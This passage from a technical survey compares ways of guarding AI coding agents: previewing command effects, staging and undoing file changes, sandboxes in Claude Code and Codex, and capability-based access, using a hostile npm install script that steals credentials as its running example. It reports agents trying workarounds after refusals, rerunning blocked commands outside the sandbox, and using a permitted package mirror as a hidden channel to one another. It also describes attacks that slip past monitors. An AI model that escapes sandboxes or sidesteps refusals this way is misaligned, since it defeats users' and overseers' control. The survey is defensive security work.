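With the network switched off, `npm install @example/parser` can't download anything. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could allow connections to package registries, because whatever a registry sends stays inside the container and disappears if Caper restores the snapshot. Suppose the developer's setup allows those connections, and the project still has the old entry that lets npm run the parser's install script.

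For the honest release, Caper would report a new package folder with compiled files, changes to `package.json` and the lockfile, and connections to the registry. For the hostile release, it would also report that a process read the cloud credentials and then tried to reach an unknown server. With this information, which the original prompt lacked, the approver should block the command, and the agent can look for another parser.

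This assumes that the container holds credentials for the script to read. Many don't. Caper lists only successful reads of protected files, so a script that looked for credentials, found none and stopped could produce the same report as the legitimate release. The theft would fail, but the approver would have accepted a malicious package that may later run somewhere with real credentials. Putting a fake credential file in the container would probably expose the attempt.

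### How well it worked

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first set had 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an agent gets a legitimate development request that can easily end in harm. The harm may come from hostile instructions in a file, a mistake by the agent, or a request that is unwise given the state of the project.

The second set is closer to the parser example. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The researchers hid this behavior in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. They also made a harmless twin of each task, with the same request and command but a tool that does only its job. Blocking the command in the twin is always a mistake.

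| System | SABER: tasks ending in harm | Hidden harm: tasks ending in harm | Hidden harm: tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| Four checkers that read the command, some with the request or conversation | 15.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 2.0–18.6% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
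| YoloFS, which lets the agent undo changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | Not applicable |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The two rows for Claude Code give the fairest comparison because they have the same agent and approving model and differ only in the approval step. Caper cut harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks. On SABER the drop was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%, probably because the harm there is more often visible in the command.

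Each system attempted each task only once. The researchers also revised SABER's scoring rules after finding false alarms in their own results, but the revision didn't change the ranking. Under the original rules, 9.0% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and at least 16.0% with each of the six other systems.

The 1.0% for harmless twins, one task out of 102, understates how intrusive Caper was. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, compared with 48.6% for auto mode. The agent also safely completed fewer SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%), because it more often declined or stopped to ask the user.

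Caper did worst at preventing data destruction. Harm still occurred in 14.3% of SABER's data-destruction tasks, compared with 2.6% of its code-tampering tasks. Deletions are easy to see in a list of effects, so the approving model probably detected many of them but wrongly classified them as what the user wanted.

The delay was modest. The model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as it took without the list of effects. The snapshots and recording added about half a second to an allowed command, and blocking a command added 1.5 seconds. But most commands in the test finished in a fraction of a second. If a twenty-minute build ended in a refusal, the user would lose those twenty minutes as well.

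### Observed effects compared with predicted ones

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the command needed to be run. In one version, a model read the command and up to 16 of the files it referred to, then predicted the effects. The approver received this prediction instead of the observed effects.

| What the approver had besides the conversation and command | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
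|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions prevented more harm than observations, but by only four tasks. They also left the approver so uncertain that it blocked most of the harmless commands. It blocked every harmless compiled program, which is understandable because the predicting model couldn't read those, but it also blocked 46.2% of the harmless tools written as simple, readable scripts. Zhang and colleagues' predictor uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so its predictions might have led to different decisions.

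Showing the changed lines mattered only when a tool overwrote a file. Without those lines, the approver saw that the file had changed size and could easily assume the change was part of the task. The number of overwriting tasks that ended in harm rose from 3 to 10 when the lines weren't shown.

Better evidence doesn't make up for a weak approver. When a less capable model was shown the observed effects, the share of harmless twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but it got no better at recognizing harmful commands, and harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

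A good approver may need little evidence. In one case, the user asked for `make migrate`, which was meant to update a database but also deleted three of its tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper reported that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because data seemed to be missing and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the script that performs the update.

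### Letting the agent undo its own mistakes

Caper requires a decision after every command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a system that lets the agent keep working and has the user review the changes at the end. The name comes from "YOLO mode", a nickname for running an agent without approvals.

They began with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described real harm or a demonstrated attack. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

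YoloFS is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk. It holds every change in a staging area, where the agent can use the changed files as if they were real. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, so the user can still see what went wrong. At the end, the user commits or discards the remaining changes. The agent can't commit its own work, because the kernel rejects commit requests from the agent's processes.

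Undoing a command doesn't help after a program has read a secret, so YoloFS controls access to files separately. By default, when a command tries to open a file in the user's home folder, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. In the parser example, the developer would see a question about the credential file, which is far easier to answer than a question about `npm install`. npm also keeps its own settings in the home folder, so the developer might first see one or two questions about harmless files.

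In 11 tests with tools that secretly damaged files, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and undid it in eight. After one code checker deleted two files, the agent remarked that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the deletions. In the other three tests it accepted the damage, though the user could still have rejected it. In one of these, a setup script overwrote the project's settings and `.env` file, which the agent considered normal for an installation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in 10 of the 11 tests and asked the user in the other.

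On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, and the agent succeeded about equally often with both. YoloFS hardly slowed reading and writing, but committing more than 100,000 files at the end of one large job took an extra 3.5 seconds.

In their comparison, Wu and colleagues judged YoloFS's staged files before any human review, although YoloFS relies on that review. YoloFS looks weaker by this measure, with 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks ending in damage, nearly all of them in runs where the agent undid nothing. The 35.3% is better read as how often the user would have had to catch the damage.

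### Keeping the old files instead of the new ones

A practical drawback of staging is that other programs can't see the changes until somebody commits them. A developer who wants to try the new parser in a program outside the staged session has to commit it first, and then can't easily undo the change.

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this, in a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language. It would change the real files immediately and save the old versions in an undo log, so that it could restore them if the user undid the command. The user could work with the result for days before deciding whether to commit it, which would only mean deleting the saved versions.

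But harmful changes would also take effect immediately. Undoing a command late can also cause trouble. If the agent has since installed a package that depends on the parser, removing only the parser breaks that package. Gyawali and colleagues would use version numbers to detect when a later command has changed the same file, but they acknowledge that dependencies between packages are much harder to detect.

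### Making sure the approved result is the one that counts

A preview is useful only if the effects the approver saw are the ones that become permanent. Some systems discard the results of the trial run and run the command again. In the parser example, npm might install a different release the second time if the attacker published one while the developer was reading the preview. Caper, YoloFS and Alcatraz avoid this by keeping the files the first run produced.

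But the real files may have changed in the meantime. While the agent installs the parser in a copy, the developer might edit `package.json` in the original folder, and committing the copy would overwrite that edit. Liang and colleagues therefore commit automatically only under this condition, which must hold for every file the isolated program read:

`last change to the real file < first time the isolated program read it`

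If the check fails, the user can discard the result, try again or merge the two versions by hand. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which saves time by running an agent's likely next steps in advance, makes a similar check before committing one. It verifies that the agent actually requested the action, that the information the action read is still current and that the action's changes still apply.

Many actions outside the file system have to happen after the approval, because nobody can stage them. Suppose a user approves an email to a mailing list and somebody joins the list before the agent sends it. The call is the same, but the message reaches an extra person. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls this problem "stale consent". Its system, EffectGuard, does a dry run, shows the user the resolved effects, such as the actual recipients, and checks again just before execution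 that nothing has been added:

`effects about to happen ⊆ effects approved`

In tests with 1,377 actions proposed by language models, approving the tool, session or arguments led to unsafe extra effects in 7.8% of cases. EffectGuard prevented all of these effects without blocking any harmless actions. Locking the approval to a snapshot of the data also prevented them all, but it blocked harmless actions whenever something irrelevant had changed. The tests used four controlled settings in which a program could work out an action's effects by a dry run, but this is rarely possible with a package's install script.

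Even a last-minute check can be out of date if something changes before the action. Santos-Grueiro, whose collection of approval flaws came up earlier, proposes commit-time authorization. The service that makes the change, such as a database, checks the approval and applies the change in one indivisible step. The approval must still be in force and cover exactly this change, and the facts it relied on must still be true.

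A single approval must meet all these conditions. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8. One manager approved a change to version 7, and another approved it for version 8 but then withdrew. A badly written program could combine the first manager's approval, which is still valid, with the second's version number and wrongly treat the change as approved.

Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small services, with 12 cases in which a change lacked valid approval. A separate check just before the change let nine through, while the indivisible check let none through. In another test, five language models used LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, and the relevant facts changed while an approval was pending. LangChain still made all 28 resulting changes. With the new check, the service made none. The check added less than a millisecond on average.

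The zeros are unsurprising because the protected services enforced the same rule that the test used for scoring. The failures of the unprotected versions are more informative, although the test deliberately created the conditions for them. For the parser, a check of this kind could confirm that the developer's approval still stands and that the release is the one they approved, but it couldn't help them decide whether to approve that release.

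### Effects that leave the copy

Restoring a snapshot doesn't retrieve data that has already gone to another computer. If the hostile script sends out the cloud credentials before anyone approves or rejects the result, the developer has to revoke them and hope that nobody has used them yet.

Caper deals with this by blocking the network, and NaSh would block it unless the user permits access. *Tether* (2026), which also runs an agent's commands in a staged environment, holds network requests until it has applied its policy, then forwards or drops them. Liang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for email, in which a stand-in mail server accepts messages but delivers them only after the user commits.

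All of these are awkward when the program needs a reply. An email program can continue without one, but npm can't unpack an archive it hasn't received. Install scripts that download something, such as Cypress's, also need a reply. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. The record would show where a script tries to connect, but Cypress's script still wouldn't receive the file it needs to install.

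In practice, then, an install needs real access to some servers. Downloading from a registry is usually harmless even if the user later discards the result, but a permitted server can also receive data. The Miasma worm uploaded stolen keys to GitHub, which many projects need during a build. Someone who allows downloads from GitHub also has to stop scripts from uploading to it, and a list of permitted addresses can't do that alone.

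Some online actions could be reversed if the service cooperated. Gyawali and colleagues propose that services offer an "undo" for each operation, with any conditions, such as a deadline. For example, a cloud provider might let a customer undo creating a server but not refund the payment. An undo function would not help with a stolen credential, because the attacker has no reason to offer one.

### Code that waits

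Caper observes only one run, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this, for example with a script that detects the container and does nothing harmful there. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, so the low rates of harm may not hold against one who does.

Caper does remove one of the attacker's options, because it keeps the result of the same run instead of installing a second time as Latch does. If the parser's install script does nothing harmful in its only run under Caper, the attacker gains nothing unless the script leaves something behind.

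Zhong and colleagues give the example of a script that replaces `~/.bashrc`, a file whose commands run whenever the user opens a terminal, and adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. Both changes would look like ordinary edits to small text files in a review, so a reviewer has to know what those files do to recognize the danger. A Git hook, like the ones `simple-git-hooks` installs, would similarly run at the next commit.

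Liang and colleagues warn that a planted startup file could replace the tool used to inspect the changes with a version that shows false results. They recommend running inspection tools outside the copy, with read-only access to it.

Caper's approving model has instructions to look for code that will run later, and they seem to help in some settings. On SABER's tasks of this kind, 20.4% ended in harm with no approval and 7.4% with Caper. But when the researchers ran Caper inside Claude Code, 18.5% ended in harm, slightly worse than the 16.7% with Claude Code's built-in auto mode. One likely reason is that Claude Code can also change files with its own editing tool, which Caper doesn't check. In the earlier setup, the agent had only the terminal.

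An attacker can also divide the harm among several commands that could each look acceptable alone. One command might copy a password into a folder of test data, and a later one might publish the folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and describes each pending action with the earlier steps that led to it. As an automatic check, the ledger sharply reduced the number of unsafe effects.

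Caper would have the most trouble with a version of the parser that has a clean install script and puts the theft in the library's main file. The approver would see a new package with many files and no suspicious behavior during the install. Caper caps its reports at 8 KB, so it would have to summarize most of the files, and the approver would probably allow the command.

When the agent runs `npm test`, Caper runs that command in the container too. If there is a credential file for the parser to read, the report shows this, and the approver can block the command. This is an advantage over a system that checks only installations. After a block, though, Caper restores the snapshot from just before `npm test`, which already includes the parser. Unless the agent understands the reason for the block and removes the parser, it stays in the project. A colleague who downloads the project and runs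 the tests without Caper would lose their own credentials.

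## Limiting what the command can reach with a sandbox

Caper evaluates what a command did after it has finished running in a copy. A sandbox lets the command work on the real project, but the operating system blocks anything outside limits set in advance. If those limits exclude the credential file, the parser can't read it during the installation or a minute later during `npm test`.

### How the operating system enforces the limits

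System calls, such as a request to open a file, go to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which either carries them out or returns an error. Normally the kernel mainly checks which user started the program. A sandbox adds limits that apply to particular processes. For the parser, this works as follows:

1. The agent's surrounding program sets the limits and starts a shell inside them.
2. The shell starts npm, npm starts the install script, and the script starts the compiler. Each process inherits the limits of the one that started it and can't lift them.
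3. The hostile script asks to open the credential file. The kernel returns an error.
4. The script may crash or try something else, but it has no credentials to send.

The kernel enforces the sandbox's limits on a process regardless of whether `npm install` started it. Anthropic writes that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits.

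On Linux, both Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the file system, in which folders can be read-only or missing. Bubblewrap can also cut the command off from the network. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel feature that rejects selected kinds of requests. In Claude Code, seccomp is optional and blocks connections to other programs on the same machine. This matters because a command that can connect to Docker, for example, can in effect control the whole computer. On macOS, both products use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that checks a process against a written profile.

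Claude Code's sandbox lets a command reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic to permitted servers and blocks the rest. Programs that don't support proxies, including most database drivers, can't connect even to a permitted server.

A sandbox also has to stop a process from gaining more privileges, because a process with administrator privileges could make the read-only folders writable again or change the firewall. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict setup in which the agent runs as an ordinary user who can't become an administrator, and a kernel setting prevents any program it starts from gaining extra privileges.

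### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

The defaults below come from Anthropic's October 2026 documentation and OpenAI's June 2026 documentation. The information on Codex's read access comes from Daniel Vaughan's blog post *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, from the end of August 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
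| Where can commands write? | The project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| What can they read? | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | The whole computer |
| Which servers can they contact? | None until somebody allows one | None |
| What can't they change inside the project? | Agent and editor settings, shell startup files, Git hooks and Git settings | The `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders |

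The rules in the last row exist because a command that could edit these files could give itself more permissions or add a hook that later runs outside the sandbox. Either product's rule would probably have stopped `simple-git-hooks` from adding its Git hooks during the Vite installation, but wouldn't have helped against Miasma's session hooks, because those came with the repository.

With these reading rules, the hostile install script can open the credential file, and only the network limits keep its contents from the attacker. Anthropic warns users about this and notes that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) reports a test in which a similar sandbox around the agent's commands stopped 18 of 74 attacks on coding agents. The sandbox blocked writes outside the project and direct network connections, but programs could still read anywhere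 and change the project's own files.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and its hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. An MCP server started through `npx` can open the credential file even with the sandbox on. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, but a setting makes it quit instead. On Windows, the sandbox is available only when the user runs Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows.

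Codex's cloud version separates installation from the agent's work. During setup, the environment can use the network to install dependencies, and it has any secrets the user configured. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This protects the secrets from the agent and from code that runs later, but a hostile install script could still read them during setup and send them out over the network.

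### A policy for the parser

Codex also has a beta feature called permission profiles, in which a user can write narrower rules. The following profile for the parser uses the format in OpenAI's *Permissions*:

```toml
default_permissions = "install-parser"

[permissions.install-parser]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.install-parser.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
"~/.npm" = "write"

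[permissions.install-parser.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".env" = "deny"

[permissions.install-parser.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.install-parser.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
```

The profile starts from Codex's standard rules for writing in the project and makes the rest of the disk unreadable, except for the system folders that common tools need, which normally include the compiler. npm can still use `~/.npm`, where it keeps downloaded packages. If Node.js is installed in the home folder, as it is with some version managers, the profile needs another line to make that installation readable. Commands can't open the project's `.env` file, and the only server they can contact is npm's registry.

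The credential file doesn't appear in the profile because the rule for the whole disk already covers it. This is safer than listing every secret on the machine, since people forget some. The profile has the following consequences for a hostile release:

| What the hostile release tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the cloud credentials, or an npm publishing key in the home folder | Blocked |
| Send data to the attacker's server, or download a trojan from it | Blocked |
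| Add a login key or a startup command in the home folder | Blocked |
| Add a Git hook to the project | Blocked |
| Read a password from an environment variable | Possible, if the command received one |
| Read the project's source code | Possible |
| Upload that code to the npm registry | Possible, if the script brings its own publishing key |
| Change the project's source files, tests or scripts | Possible |
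| Return wrong results when the service uses the parser | Possible |

A process receives its environment variables when it starts, so rules about files don't cover them. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can list variables to remove before it runs a sandboxed command. *Flowsh* (2026), a research system that also tracks where data came from, clears all environment variables.

The registry is a problem because npm downloads and publishes packages through the same server. The install script doesn't need to publish anything, but it has the same network access as npm because it runs under the same limits. Separate limits for each package would avoid this.

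Changes to the project can also cause harm after the sandboxed command has ended. OpenAI warns that other people or tools may later run the altered files without a sandbox. Suppose the install script changes what `npm test` does. The agent's test run would stay within the sandbox's limits, but a developer who typed `npm test` in an ordinary terminal would run the new commands with full access. Similarly, code in the parser's main file that steals data would succeed once the developer started the service by hand.

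The legitimate release may fail under this profile too. node-gyp, the tool that compiles the C++ code, needs some Node.js files and usually downloads them from nodejs.org the first time. The profile blocks that server. The developer could add it to the allowed list, but the next package might need another.

### Why a fixed list of servers doesn't fit

Davidovich and colleagues' strict setup shows how hard it is to choose a good list of allowed domains. Its proxy allowed 205 domains, based on the default list for Claude Code's web version, plus the server of whichever agent was running. The standard solutions to 36 of the 89 tasks in their test downloaded material from a total of 30 domains, only nine of which were on the list. Agents could usually get the same material from a permitted server, but one task needed a file available only from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

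Davidovich and colleagues also include in the same list GitHub, GitLab and all of Amazon's cloud domains, where anyone can open an account and receive data. The list could therefore let stolen data out while blocking a legitimate command that needs one of the 21 missing domains.

By default, Anthropic's proxy can read the server's name but not the contents of an encrypted connection, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. It also relies on the program to supply the server's name, so a program may be able to reach a server that isn't on the list. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation used a package mirror they were allowed to reach as an unintended channel to one another.

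A separate list for each command would be narrower. In Claude Code's auto mode with the sandbox on, the agent names the extra servers a command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. Approval allows access to those servers only while that command runs. For the parser, the agent would presumably name npm's registry. If the hostile script then tried to contact the attacker's server, the proxy would refuse, and the agent would see the server's name in the result. To let the connection through, the agent would have to resubmit the command with that name on the list, which would give the classifier evidence that the original request lacked. An attacker could still choose a server name that looks like an ordinary download site.

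A proxy can also check what a program does on a permitted server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a proxy for Git in the web version of Claude Code. The real GitHub credentials stay outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload changes, the proxy checks the operation, including whether it goes to the configured branch, and only then adds the credentials. A similar proxy for npm could allow downloads and refuse publishing. But each service needs its own check, which would be much harder to write for a service that accepts arbitrary files.

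For other secrets, Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder. When the command uses the placeholder in a request to an approved server, the proxy replaces it with the real value. A script that copied the placeholder would not get the secret. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which is still an experimental option. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked credential files instead.

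### When the agent asks to leave the sandbox

When the harmless release fails to install because it can't reach nodejs.org, the agent can ask for access to that server. An approver can judge this request fairly well because it is for one specific effect. But Claude Code's agent may also try to rerun the whole command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user then gets a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" with the familiar text `npm install @example/parser`. Approving it would give either release the developer's full access.

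The approver then has to judge the command again, in a worse position than before, because the sandbox has just stopped something, the agent has an explanation, and the user wants the install to work. An attacker could exploit this by making a hostile package's installation fail whenever it can't reach the network.

According to Anthropic, the settings determine who decides whether the retry runs. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the command. In a mode that bypasses permission checks, the retry runs without a prompt. A standing permission for the command also covers the retry, so a developer who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm install *` would see no prompt, and the install script would run with full access.

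Users can turn off these retries with a setting called strict sandbox mode. They can still exempt particular commands from the sandbox, and some tools, including Docker, need this exemption. Claude Code matches these exemptions against the command text. If an exempt command takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit the file and then run the command with the user's access.

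In Codex, installing the parser usually begins with a request to leave the sandbox, because the installation needs a download. Trębacz and colleagues report that in the snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, the reviewing model approved 713 of 720 such requests. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

Most requests to the reviewer are for mundane network access or simple scripts, so a 99% approval rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. The reviewer refused 99.3% of the harmful actions in tests with invented attacks that used hidden instructions, and 90.3% in another test where the agent did more damage than the user's request justified. These results don't show how it would handle the parser case, where the user wants exactly the action requested. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the recent conversation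 and the exact request. It can look up more information but rarely does, and the parser's code isn't on the disk yet for it to inspect.

Refusals must be enforced, because an agent may respond to one by trying another way to finish the task. Codex instructs the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround, and ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

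If too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox instead of approving exceptions indefinitely. For the parser, that would mean adding nodejs.org to the profile, so that the whole installation could run inside the sandbox and the credential file would remain unreadable. OpenAI also advises against broad standing permissions, such as one for every command that begins with `python`, because they can remove the boundary that the reviewer is supposed to guard.

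### What sandboxing saves and what it costs

A sandbox can eliminate many permission prompts because an agent doesn't need approval for work that stays within the sandbox's limits. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. The company didn't explain how it measured this or which tasks it included, so other users may see a different reduction. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

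Limits that are too tight can lead users to turn the sandbox off. Trębacz and colleagues found that the interruptions frustrated some Codex users enough that they switched to full access, which has no sandbox.

Davidovich and colleagues measured what strict limits do to an agent's work. Their Boundary-Bench, published in August 2026, adds security rules to Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. They tested 12 pairs, each consisting of a model and its harness, the program that lets the model act. Every pair attempted each task three times under each of three policies:

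- With no restrictions, the agent had administrator rights, a writable disk and an open network.
- In the middle policy, it lost only the administrator rights.
- The strictest policy also limited the network to the 205 domains, made the disk read-only outside a few working folders and blocked further ways of gaining privileges.

Compared with no restrictions, the strictest policy lowered the success rate of all 12 pairs by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their average cost per task by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, but its cost rose by only 21.4%.

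Some of the failures were unavoidable. The researchers found a permitted solution for 82 tasks, in 32 cases by writing a new one themselves. The policy ruled out the other seven. Six of them required writing to a protected system folder, and the seventh was the one that needed the file from Hugging Face. On the 82 solvable tasks, the runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
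|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Losing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points of lost success. An agent on a developer's laptop usually doesn't have those rights, so turning on a sandbox there may reduce success by less than 7.4 points.

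The agents rarely stopped when they hit a limit. They looked for another source or built a missing tool, which took time and money. In runs where the proxy refused any connections, it refused an average of 10.5. Nobody had told the agents about the rules, and they received only ordinary system errors. Telling agents the rules in advance might reduce the wasted effort.

Most of the drop came from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. An organization could therefore estimate how much a policy would reduce task success by checking which of its usual procedures still run under it.

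The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the file rules from that of the network rules, because the strictest policy introduced both at once. It also can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. When the researchers swapped two models' harnesses, both models succeeded less often under every policy. The full losses are also slightly too high, because the benchmark's automatic checks rejected some valid solutions to two tasks.

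Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the restrictions hinder agents, not whether they stop attacks. Their strictest policy still let agents read the whole disk, so the results don't show how much agents would be hindered by hiding files, which is what protects the credentials in the parser example.

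## Giving each piece of code only the access it needs

A sandbox around a whole command applies the same limits to npm, the install script and the compiler. In an older approach, dating to work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in 1966, each program gets its own access from whoever starts it.

### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for this approach comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. As Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own folder, SYSX, so Tymshare let it write to any file in that folder.

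The company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to it. The compiler had permission to write in that folder, so it overwrote the records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but it was written before that folder had a name, and some people had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file in particular, but somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare let programs choose between their own access and the customer's, but soon found that some programs needed more than two choices. Hardy once wrote out the conditions for opening a file and needed fourteen ANDs and ORs.

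He calls the compiler a confused deputy because it worked for two parties, had access from both, and could not specify whose access to use for each file.

npm is in a similar position when it installs @example/parser. It has the developer's access, and it follows instructions in a package that a stranger wrote. The agent is a deputy too, since it uses the same access while acting on text from web pages and package descriptions. The comparison isn't exact, because Tymshare's compiler was honest and the attacker's install script isn't. Hardy regards such Trojan horses as a companion problem with the same root: anyone who runs a program gives it all of their own access.

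### Ambient authority and least privilege

Ambient authority is access a program has because of who started it, without anyone having granted it for the task. Miller and Shapiro illustrate it with Solitaire in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). The game needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save to one file. On an ordinary computer, it can also search the player's email for something worth selling without breaking any of the system's rules.

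This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. They also recommended denying access by default and listing what is allowed. People notice when a necessary item is missing from such a list because a program fails, whereas a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed for years because everything keeps working.

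Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that both copy a file:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the first command, the shell passes two names to `cp`, which has to find and open the files itself. The user could have typed any name, so `cp` needs access to every file the user can open. In the second, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` a handle to each. On today's systems `cat` also has the user's full access, but it doesn't use that access here, so an operating system could remove it without breaking the command.

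These handles work as capabilities. A capability identifies a resource and permits its use, and a program can't create one by guessing a name. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket". With capabilities, Tymshare's compiler would have had one for the statistics file and received another from the customer for the debugging output. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file to pass on.

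### What code may do and what it can bring about

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can bring about through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, so Bob has the authority to read the file without permission. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined both terms for a small programming language.

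A list of permitted commands controls only permissions. Suppose a developer lets the agent run `npm install` and `npm test` but forbids it to open the credential file or run `curl`, a program for transferring data. An attacker who publishes a package has no permissions on that machine. But npm can open the credential file and contact any server, and it runs the package's script with the same access. The attacker therefore has the authority to steal the credentials despite the ban on `curl`. Forbidding more commands wouldn't help as long as one permitted command runs other people's code.

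A program's exact authority depends on how all the programs around it behave, which nobody can predict in general. It does have limits on both sides:

`direct permissions ⊆ authority ⊆ everything reachable in the access graph`

The access graph shows which program holds a handle to what. An upper limit on what a program could reach comes from assuming that every program passes on everything it has. This limit may be much too large, but anything outside it is definitely out of reach. Miller and Shapiro therefore describe the answer to whether a program can reach something as a reliable "no" or a "maybe".

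With ambient authority, an install script can reach whatever the developer can, so the approver can almost never rule out that it will access a given resource. If the script starts with only two or three handles, the approver can rule out access to most resources without reading the script. Zhang and colleagues' proof still applies, since the approver can't tell the two parser releases apart, but neither release can reach the credentials.

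This reasoning works only if a program can't get access to a resource except by receiving a handle from another program that holds it or by creating the resource itself. Miller and Shapiro summarize this rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

A small trusted program can narrow access further. For example, a proxy could hold the real connection to npm's registry and allow downloads but not publishing. npm would receive a handle only to the proxy. Miller and Shapiro similarly treat read-only access to a file as full access to a second object that only answers queries.

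### Installing the parser by handing over access

In a capability system, the installation of @example/parser could go like this:

1. The agent's surrounding program gives npm two handles, one to the project's package folder and one to a download-only connection to the registry.
2. npm downloads the package and unpacks it.
3. npm starts the install script, supplies the package's source code as input, and gives it a handle to one empty output folder. It doesn't pass on its own two handles.
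4. The script compiles the C++ code and writes the result to the output folder.
5. The hostile script then asks for the credential file by its path. It has no handle to that file and no way to turn the path into one. It can't contact the attacker's server either.

Here the developer approves by granting access. They decide whether this script may write to this folder, and saying yes is safe for both releases during the installation. The approval can't leave out a read of the credential file, because the script can read only the files it has been given. If a later release needed that file, somebody would have to request it by name, and the developer would presumably ask why a parser needs cloud credentials.

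In practice the script needs more handles than this, because the compiler is a separate program with its own libraries. The compiled parser will run again during `npm test`, when it needs its own limits.

### Capsicum

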